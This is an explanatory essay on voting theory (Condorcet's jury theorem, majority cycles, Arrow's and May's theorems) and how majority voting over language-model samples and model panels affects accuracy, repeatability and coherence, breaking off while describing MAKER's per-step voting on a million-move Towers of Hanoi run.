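# Voting over AI answers and voting over AI preferences

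## Two questions a vote can answer

The mathematical study of majority voting goes back largely to a 1785 book by the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, the *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* counts it among the most cited and least read works in voting theory. It is cited mostly for two results, the jury theorem and the voting paradox. The jury theorem gives conditions under which the majority of a group is more likely to be right than any single member. The voting paradox is that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when no member has circular preferences.

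These results concern different uses of a vote. Suppose a committee of engineers votes on whether a bridge is safe. Whether the bridge will carry its load doesn't depend on the vote, and each engineer's vote is evidence about the bridge. Epistemic aggregation means combining such votes to estimate an answer that is correct or incorrect independently of them. Now suppose three friends vote on where to hold a party. They may agree about the price of every venue, the distance and the weather forecast and still want different things, and none of them need be mistaken. Preference aggregation means combining such rankings or valuations, where no independent fact makes one of them correct.

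Political philosophers have long argued over a similar division, whether political outcomes ought to be right or ought to be fair. List and Goodin (2001) note in *Epistemic Democracy* that one can defend democracy on either ground or on both. The jury theorem bears only on whether outcomes are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies to decisions that can be factually correct or incorrect, and judgments of taste may not qualify. Several theorists had used the theorem to defend Rousseau's thesis that the general will is infallible, but *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* reads him as holding that the majority opinion constitutes the general will, rather than merely being strong evidence of it. On that reading, the vote creates the answer, so there is no independent answer for it to get right and the theorem does not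 apply.

You can't always tell from a question's wording which kind it is. "Which venue is best?" could mean "Which venue can seat forty people?" or "Which venue would most of the guests choose?" Both have answers, but the answer to the second is a fact about the guests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. It helps to ask what would show an answer to be wrong, though for some moral questions philosophers disagree about whether anything would.

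A program can also take a vote among the outputs of a single language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers. Each output is called a sample. To hold a vote, the program runs the prompt, say, eleven times and returns the most common final answer among the samples.

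A vote of this kind directly estimates the model's most frequent answer to the prompt. That answer may not be correct, and some prompts have no correct answer. These differences are easy to overlook because the counting procedure is the same in every case. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining the answers of several models, assumes that every question has a ground-truth answer and gives a pairwise preference as an example of a question with two candidate answers. The assumption is harmless if something outside the vote, such as a human judge's label, determines which preference is right. Otherwise, the algorithm still returns a winner, but there is no right answer against which to measure its accuracy.

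### The jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem in its simplest form has three premises. There are exactly two options, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option, called the voter's competence, and *p* is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right does not change the probability that another was. If the number of voters, *n*, is odd, which rules out ties, the probability of a correct majority rises with *n* and approaches 1.

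The binomial distribution gives the exact figure. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), a paper on groups of language models, uses the standard formula, which for odd *n* is

$$P_n(\text{correct}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that a particular set of *k* voters is right and the rest are wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts the possible sets. The sum covers every *k* large enough to be a majority. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter.

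Larger groups gain much more, provided that competence is on the right side of one half:

| Competence of each voter | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

Adding two voters to a group with an odd number of members shows why size helps. The new voters can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. In such a split, the votes other than the deciding one are evenly balanced, so the old majority was right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*. The new voters correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − *p*)*p*², when both are right, and overturn a correct one with probability *p*(1 − *p*)², when both are wrong. At a competence of 0.6 these probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so the pair makes the group more accurate. At 0.4 the probabilities are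 swapped, and the pair makes the group less accurate.

When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Its accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows, so a single voter is more reliable than a larger group. At exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference. The theorem gives no reason to think that voters are competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats competence as an empirical assumption that depends on the decision at hand. Without knowing whether *p* is above or below one half, we cannot know whether adding voters will help or hurt. Even when *p* is above one half, the gain can be slow. With a competence of 0.51, for example, the majority of a group of 1,001 voters is right only about 74 per cent of the time.

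When the premises hold and the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone votes, no other way of combining the votes is right more often than majority rule. But the premise of independence can fail even when voters never speak to one another, because they may share misleading evidence. Samples from one model also share everything the model learned in training.

The restriction to two options is less serious. List and Goodin proved a version for any finite number of options, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter then only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. If every voter picks the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2, a large enough independent group will almost certainly put the right answer first, although most of its members are wrong. *Multi-Agent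 Collaborative Intelligence*, however, argues that when a question has very many possible answers, votes scatter and agreement becomes rare. This is a bigger problem for a rule that waits for a majority than for one that returns the most common answer, although with few votes and many possible answers, the most common answer may lead by chance.

### A majority that goes in a circle

Return to the party. Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing among the beach, a garden and a hall, and each of them has a definite ranking:

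| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | beach | garden | hall |
| Ben | garden | hall | beach |
| Chloe | hall | beach | garden |

Ana and Chloe prefer the beach to the garden, so the beach wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer the garden to the hall, so the garden wins by two to one. Ben and Chloe prefer the hall to the beach, so the hall wins by the same margin. The group therefore prefers the beach to the garden, the garden to the hall, and the hall to the beach, which is called a majority cycle. The cycle violates transitivity, the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, even though each friend's own preferences satisfy it.

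Whichever venue the friends choose, a majority would prefer another. If they vote on two venues and then put the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result. Starting with the beach against the garden leads to the hall, starting with the garden against the hall leads to the beach, and starting with the hall against the beach leads to the garden. Adding voters doesn't help. With thirty-three people behind each of the three rankings, every contest ends 66 to 33 and the cycle remains. Larger groups help in the jury theorem because individual mistakes cancel out, but mistakes don't cause this cycle.

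Urken, drawing on the historian Keith Baker, writes that Condorcet regarded the cycle as an "effect", not a paradox, and cared about intransitive majorities only in so far as they kept a group from reaching a correct choice. If the options have a true order, a cycle shows that at least one of the three majorities is mistaken. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking in such cases. The options for the party have no true order. Each of the three majorities accurately reflects what most of the friends want, even though together they form a cycle.

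How often this happens depends on the voters. Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of these (about 5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. If every combination is equally likely, the proportion grows with the number of voters and the number of options. But real groups seldom have preferences spread evenly over every possible ranking, and even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on social choice.

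### Arrow's theorem

A natural reaction is to blame pairwise majority voting and look for a better rule. The American economist Kenneth Arrow studied the whole class of possible rules in 1951. He considered any procedure that takes a ranking from each voter, with ties allowed, and produces a comparison of every pair of options for the group. He then set five conditions:

- The rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, however much the voters disagree. (The technical name is universal domain.)
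- The group's comparisons must form a complete and transitive ranking, with no cycles. (Ordering.)
- If every voter prefers A to B, the group must prefer A to B. (The weak Pareto principle, or unanimity.)
- The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the voters rank A against B, and not on where they place C. (Independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- No single voter may have the power to settle every comparison regardless of what the others want. (Non-dictatorship.)

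Arrow proved that with at least two voters and at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except ordering, as the party example shows. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) show that any rule that meets the four conditions other than ordering must produce a cycle for some combination of rankings. They also prove that for some combination the cycle includes every option. This is a stronger result because a cycle among only three of ten options could still leave a fourth that beats them all, while a cycle through all ten leaves no first or last place.

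Voting rules that avoid cycles give up other desirable properties. The Borda count, which Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended, always yields a proper ranking but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With four options, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second, and so on. Suppose that, of fifteen voters, six rank the options X, Z, W, Y; eight rank them Z, X, Y, W; and one ranks them Y, X, Z, W. Option Z wins with 52 points to 51 for X. If the last voter changes to X, Y, W, Z, option X wins with 52 points to 51 for Z. The last voter preferred X to Z both times, so the result reversed only because that voter moved the other two options.

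Arrow's theorem is narrower than the claim, sometimes attributed to him, that collective choice or democracy is hopeless. A rule fails one of the theorem's conditions if it breaks down for a single combination of rankings, even one that no actual group holds, so the theorem does not imply that majority cycles are common. It also does not cover voters whose rankings share a suitable structure. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from a favourite point. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats or ties with every other option. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, which do not record whether Ana likes the beach a little more than the garden or hates gardens. If voters can report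 how strong their preferences are, and those strengths can be compared between people, other rules become available. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning, but the economist Amartya Sen and many after him have disagreed.

Arrow's proof doesn't depend on what the rankings represent, so it applies to rankings of hypotheses by plausibility as well as to rankings of venues by appeal. But the reason for insisting on the five conditions differs between the two cases. When there is a fact to find, we can judge a rule by how often it finds the fact, and a rule that breaks a condition may be worth using because it is accurate. We can't score rules this way for the party, so the choice of rule has to rest on what counts as treating the friends fairly.

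Fairness matters less when the voters are samples. Non-dictatorship protects people, who each have a claim to a say in what the group does, and a sample of text has no obvious claim of that kind. To get a transitive ranking from a model, a program could request a complete ranking in each sample, use the first one without contradictions, and discard the rest. This is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, or close to it, and it cannot produce a cycle. However, it ignores any information in the discarded samples, and another run may select a different ranking.

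### Why two options are safe

None of these difficulties arises in a single vote between two options. A cycle needs at least three comparisons, and a vote between A and B makes only one. For this case, Kenneth May proved a theorem in 1952 that supports majority rule without mentioning truth. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes. It treats all voters alike. It treats both options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result. Finally, a voter who moves towards an option never hurts that option, and breaks a tie in its favour.

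May's theorem therefore supports a majority vote about a party as much as one about a bridge, and it may suit the party better. The theorem requires equal treatment of both options, which makes sense for two venues. It makes less sense for the bridge, because a wrong verdict of "safe" can kill people, whereas a wrong verdict of "unsafe" only leads to an inspection. An engineering panel might reasonably demand a two-thirds majority before it opens the bridge, much as criminal law presumes innocence. Majority rule also has a utilitarian justification for the party, since it disappoints the fewest people if everyone cares equally about the result. If they care unequally, a weighted vote does better, with each person's weight proportional to what they stand to gain or lose.

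A series of votes can produce an incoherent result even when each vote is sound on its own, so examining the votes one at a time will not reveal the problem. The friends' cycle consists of three votes, each with two options and a clear winner, and the results conflict only when taken together. The same thing can happen without any ranking. Suppose the friends can afford two of three extras: a band, a caterer and a photographer. Ana wants the band and the caterer, Ben wants the caterer and the photographer, and Chloe wants the band and the photographer. If they vote on each extra separately, each passes by two votes to one, and the group orders all three with money for only two, even though each friend's list was affordable. Incoherence requires at least three options or several decisions that constrain one another.

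### Accuracy, repeatability and coherence

It helps to keep apart three properties that a system's answers can have, all of which people are inclined to call reliability.

Accuracy is agreement with a fact outside the system, such as answering Canberra when asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. Repeatability is giving the same answer on a rerun, even a wrong one, such as answering Sydney both today and tomorrow. Coherence means that choices fit together. For example, a coherent system that chooses the beach over the garden and the garden over the hall also chooses the beach over the hall. Preference coherence is the degree to which choices that express preferences fit one consistent ordering or utility function (a function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers preferred). Researchers most often test transitivity, the part of coherence shown in the beach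 example.

Voting makes a system's answers much more repeatable, as the arithmetic of the jury theorem shows. Suppose a model returns answer A in 60 per cent of samples and answer B in the rest. Two single samples agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. Two separate votes of 101 samples each agree about 96 per cent of the time, because each vote returns A with probability 0.979. This gain in repeatability is the same whether or not A is correct, but the vote makes the system more accurate if A is correct and much less accurate if B is. If the question has no correct answer, such as which venue to book, the vote makes the choice more predictable without affecting accuracy.

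A vote can also give repeatable but incoherent results. Suppose a model's samples follow Ana's ranking a third of the time, Ben's a third and Chloe's a third. For each pair of venues, two thirds of the samples favour the same option. A vote of 101 samples on each pair would almost always choose the beach over the garden, the garden over the hall and the hall over the beach. With a single sample per pair, the choices would sometimes form a consistent ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports tests on seven language models that found intransitive choices that random noise around a single ranking could not explain.

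A system can also be coherent and wrong throughout. If it ranks cities by population in exactly the reverse of their true order, its answers are transitive but all false. A system that gets every comparison of city populations right will also give transitive answers, because the populations themselves form an order. Choices among party venues have no such order behind them, so even a perfect record on populations would not show that the system's choices of venue are coherent.

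## Maths and factual questions put to a model many times

17 × 24 is 408 regardless of what anyone wants, so a vote over a model's answers to that question can only be epistemic aggregation. Wang and colleagues introduced the standard method, self-consistency, in 2022. It samples several reasoning paths from one model and returns the most common final answer.

A program that uses self-consistency asks the model to write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. The program sends the same prompt many times with a setting called temperature above zero, because at zero the software always picks the most likely next fragment of text and the outputs would be nearly identical. It then extracts the final answer from each output and ignores the reasoning, so two samples that reach 408 by different routes count as two votes for 408.

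Early gains from voting were large. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B model solved 56.5 per cent of the school word problems in the GSM8K test with one chain of thought, and 74.4 per cent with a vote over forty.

Newer models solve most such problems at the first attempt, which leaves a vote little to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains now level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. Voting still helps on harder problems. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, report results for three open reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. The votes here used only four samples:

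| Test | Single answer | Vote of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (average of 9 results) | 65.6% | 74.8% |
| Graduate-level science (average of 3 results) | 61.1% | 63.2% |
| All 12 results | 64.5% | 71.8% |

The maths gain is less certain than it looks, because each maths test has only 15 or 30 questions and the single-answer figures come from an earlier paper. The models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may gain less. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that when small models answered hard science questions, a vote of 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the problems.

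### The vote settles on the most common answer

Suppose the correct answer to a maths question is 18. A model's samples give 18 with probability 40 per cent, 20 with probability 25 per cent, 24 with probability 20 per cent and 36 with probability 15 per cent. A second question produces exactly the same spread of answers, but its correct answer is 20. The chance that the vote is right then depends on the number of samples as follows:

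| | 1 sample | 101 samples | 401 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is 18 | 40% | about 97% | over 99.9% |
| Correct answer is 20 | 25% | about 3% | under 0.1% |

The vote almost always returns 18 for both questions. Because the tallies look alike, a program that has only the tallies cannot determine which question it has answered correctly.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that a vote over independent samples converges on the model's most probable answer, and *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives an explicit bound. Let γ be the most probable answer's lead over the runner-up, and let *A* be the number of possible answers. A vote of *K* samples returns the most probable answer with probability at least

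$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the example, γ is 0.15 and *A* is 4, so 500 samples guarantee a probability of at least 98.9 per cent. The bound is cautious, since the true probability passes that level well before 500 samples, and it does not depend on which answer is correct. Halving the lead quadruples the number of samples that the bound requires, because the lead is squared in the formula.

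A test score can hide this problem. If half the questions on a test resemble the first example and half the second, voting raises the score from 32.5 per cent to about 50 per cent while making the model less accurate on the second half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which can be true only of questions like the first example. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested whether two signals that take little computation could identify in advance which questions to put to a vote. It used the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each next fragment of text, but neither worked.

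Voting also helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Self-consistency raised accuracy from 74.2 to 80.8 per cent on GSM8K, but only from 11.7 to 12.5 per cent on a set of harder competition problems.

### Samples that err together

For a fixed question, repeated samples are independent, in that one sample's answer has no effect on the next. But some questions are harder for the model than others, so across a whole test, a wrong first sample suggests that the question is hard and that the second sample is more likely to be wrong too. Mistakes that voters or samples tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors.

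To see what correlation costs, let $X_i$ be 1 if vote *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each $X_i$ has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average competence. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, each pair has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The share of correct votes among *n* is the average of the $X_i$, and its variance adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\,p(1-p)+n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{n^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

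With *m* independent votes the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

When the correlation *r* between votes is 0.3, 25 votes are equivalent to 25/8.2, or about 3, independent votes. Adding another hundred raises this only to 3.3, and no number of votes can raise it above 1/*r*.

The formula measures how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right. A model might answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 30 per cent of the time. Its average competence is 0.6 and the correlation between two samples is 0.375, so by the formula 25 votes are worth 2.5 independent ones. Two or three independent votes at a competence of 0.6 would be right at least as often as one. But the majority of the 25 is right only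 about 51 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half. Average competence above one half therefore does not guarantee that voting helps.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers that might contain common misconceptions. Their statistical model assumes that each vote depends on whether a hidden score is above a cut-off, and they estimated the correlation between these scores. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00. Taking the majority of three samples barely reduced the loss from errors.

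### Yes-or-no questions with nothing to check them

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when no program can check their answers. They gave five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, four sets of questions with two possible answers each. The sets were 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a short scenario makes sense, 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 100 questions the researchers wrote about events after the models' training data ended.

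For every question they drew 25 samples from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. They also pooled the models' samples at 1.0 into crowds of 125 votes. They then compared five voting rules:

- Plain majority voting.
- Taking the answer with the highest stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- Weighting each vote by its stated confidence.
- Weighting each vote by how popular the model predicts the answer will be.
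- Choosing the answer that receives more votes than the voters predicted, known as the Surprisingly Popular rule.

The last rule can select the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80 per cent of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95 per cent to agree with them. The other 20 per cent know that it is Harrisburg and expect 80 per cent to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92 per cent, but only 80 per cent choose it, so the rule selects Harrisburg.

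None of the five rules gave a consistent gain, either within one model or across the pooled crowds. The table shows the average accuracy of single samples, followed by that of a majority vote of 25, at a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | BoolQ | Future events | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 52.6 → 53.8 | not reported | 27.3 → 28.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
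| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 28.2 → 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |

Two of the four question sets could hardly have shown a gain from voting. The models were right about future events no more than half the time, and the jury theorem predicts no gain when each voter is right half the time, even if the voters are independent. On the expert questions they did far worse than guessing, probably in part because the makers of that exam had removed questions that leading models could already answer. BoolQ is a fairer test. Two models gained there and three did not, but with 100 questions the margin of error is nearly ten points, so a real gain of a few points could easily be missed.

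The falls of more than 20 points on Com2Sense are harder to interpret. Voting can lower a score that much if nearly all the correct majorities are unanimous and the wrong ones are narrow, but that pattern would be unusual, and the paper doesn't explain the falls. I would not put much weight on those three results.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors, and they ran a control to test whether shared knowledge could explain them. They generated 10,000 prompts, each with 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D, none of which was correct. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs of models agreed above chance, with correlations as high as 0.35, and the pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

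Kappa already adjusts for any letter that both models choose often, so their choices must have varied with the random strings in similar ways. The control shows that models can agree without knowing anything relevant. It does not show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

### Why voting works in maths

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept that voting helps in maths, and they attribute this to verifiers, which are programs such as proof checkers that can filter out wrong answers. But plain majority voting only compares the answers with one another, without a verifier to check them. The gains on GSM8K and competition maths came from this procedure, with the answer key used only for scoring.

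Their own maths results also count against the explanation. They sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH test, and the most common answer was wrong on only 3.9 to 25.8 per cent of the problems, depending on the model. On AIME, a harder competition, the most common answer was wrong on 3.9 to 75.8 per cent of problems, so it was unreliable for some models.

With a reliable verifier, a program needs only one correct sample, however rare, whereas a vote succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) describes this difference mathematically. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already observed that, with more samples, the accuracy of the vote soon levelled off while the chance of at least one correct sample kept rising. In the earlier example where the correct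 answer is 20, a batch of 25 samples contains a 20 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so a reliable verifier would almost always find it, even though a vote would usually reject it.

A better explanation for voting's success in maths is that there are many possible wrong answers. Mistakes in a long calculation can lead to different numbers, so the correct answer can win with 40 per cent of the samples. On a yes-or-no question, every mistake gives the same wrong answer, so a correct answer with 40 per cent of the samples loses. In this respect, two-option questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although the paper calls them the most favourable.

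Even in maths, wrong answers can cluster, which makes them harder for correct answers to outvote. On the MATH problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up between 65 and 87 per cent of all wrong responses. Reasoning may increase this clustering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two randomly drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

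Further checking can correct a wrong majority answer, but it can also overturn a right one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls the first change a rescue and the second a regression, and counts them separately. Separate counts are useful because a method with ten rescues and nine regressions has the same net gain as one with a single rescue and no regressions.

### Panels of different models

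A panel of different models might do better than one model that repeats its own mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of three language tests. In two of the tests, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it decides which of two explanations fits a story better. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so an error here means disagreement with a human majority.

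On the main test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula then gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where the same judges erred independently, the panel scored about 22 points higher. On the other two tests the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent and by 91.2 to 88.7 per cent.

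Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar result with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best model was 90.5 per cent accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

Both studies compare the panel with its best member, but identifying that member requires knowing the correct answers. For someone who doesn't know which model is best, the average member is a more useful comparison, and the panel looks much better against it. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the main test, 4.5 points below their panel. The models in the Colombian study averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen. A panel therefore gives some protection against picking a poor model, but it is much less useful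 than knowing which model is good.

Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. This doesn't follow, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Correlation also makes a unanimous panel less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that good independent advisers often disagree. Twenty advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, yet at least two of them dissent about 61 per cent of the time. When such advisers all agree, they are almost certainly right, but Kohli's nine judges were right on only 90.9 per cent of the items on which they all agreed.

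### Weights, thresholds and better-chosen members

One response is to give more accurate models more weight. For two options and models that err independently, *Beyond Majority Voting* derives the best weight for a model of accuracy *x* as ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). A model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85, so the first outvotes two models like the second but loses to three. Weighting helps much less when errors are correlated. On Kohli's panels, weighting by accuracy and another established method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

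Repeated samples from one model all have the same accuracy, so any weights must be based on the samples. Parascandolo and colleagues give shorter chains of thought more weight, because longer chains are more often wrong. This raised the average score in their four-sample tests from 71.8 to 73.7 per cent. Confidence appears less useful. Althoubi tried weighting by confidence in 280 combinations of method, test and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

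Another response is to change the number of votes needed for approval, which makes better use of the votes but adds no new information. Li and Hai assume that wrong approvals and wrong rejections differ in severity, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected loss. On questions set aside for testing, this reduced the loss by 15.7 per cent compared with majority voting. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the difference in severity, and the rest from modelling the correlations.

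Changing which models vote can improve the result. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a method that selects each new model by how much its answers add to those of the models already chosen. In one of the paper's medical examples, a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72 per cent gets a question right, while a panel with an average of 81 per cent gets it wrong because most of its GPT models make the same mistake. Across three datasets, the method did better than picking the most accurate models.

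Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In the Colombian study, models with similar accuracy gave similar answers even when they came from different companies. After adjusting for ability and subject, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being in the same family and sharing errors. A panel's designer therefore has to measure which models share errors.

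Some correlation will usually remain, and it limits what any panel can achieve. If every model has accuracy *p* > ½ and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an ever larger panel approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between open models from different families. With models that are right 80 per cent of the time, the formula then gives an error rate of about 14 per cent for an infinitely large panel. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, no other way of combining the votes can go below this limit.

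A program can get past the limit by using more information than the votes. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds where several chains of thought diverge and has another model judge which branch has better support. They trained this judge on problems with known answers. The system beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. On GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

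## A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

In the maths tests, each vote settled one question. Many tasks consist of thousands of steps that depend on one another, so even a small error rate can ruin the result. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.999 completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, and a million steps practically never. MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, deals with this by holding a vote at every step. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error.

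The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, always the top disk on its peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to the third peg. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. The smallest number of moves for *n* disks is therefore twice the number for *n* − 1 disks, plus one, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves.

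A simple strategy solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. On every other turn, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise, going from the third peg back to the first. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. No disk can be placed on the smallest one, so this move must be between the other two pegs, and only the smaller of their top disks can move.

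A short computer program can follow this strategy perfectly, so solving the puzzle doesn't require a language model. The puzzle is a useful test because researchers know the correct move at every step. Apple researchers had used it to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

### One move per sample

MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, but no other record of the game. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions, and the program passes the winning reply to the next step. Two replies count as votes for the same candidate only if both the move and the positions match. At one step, two wrong replies proposed the same illegal move but put the disk in different places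 in the stack, so they counted as separate candidates.

Before counting a reply, the program checks it for signs of confusion. It discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) and draws another. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model missed that the smallest disk was on top of disk 2. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated itself until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. The format check also rejects replies that lose or duplicate a disk, but it doesn't test whether the move is legal or correct, which is left to the vote.

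### Voting until one answer leads by *k*

MAKER keeps drawing samples for each step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, so the number of votes isn't fixed in advance. With *k* = 3, a step might end 3–0, 4–1 or 10–7.

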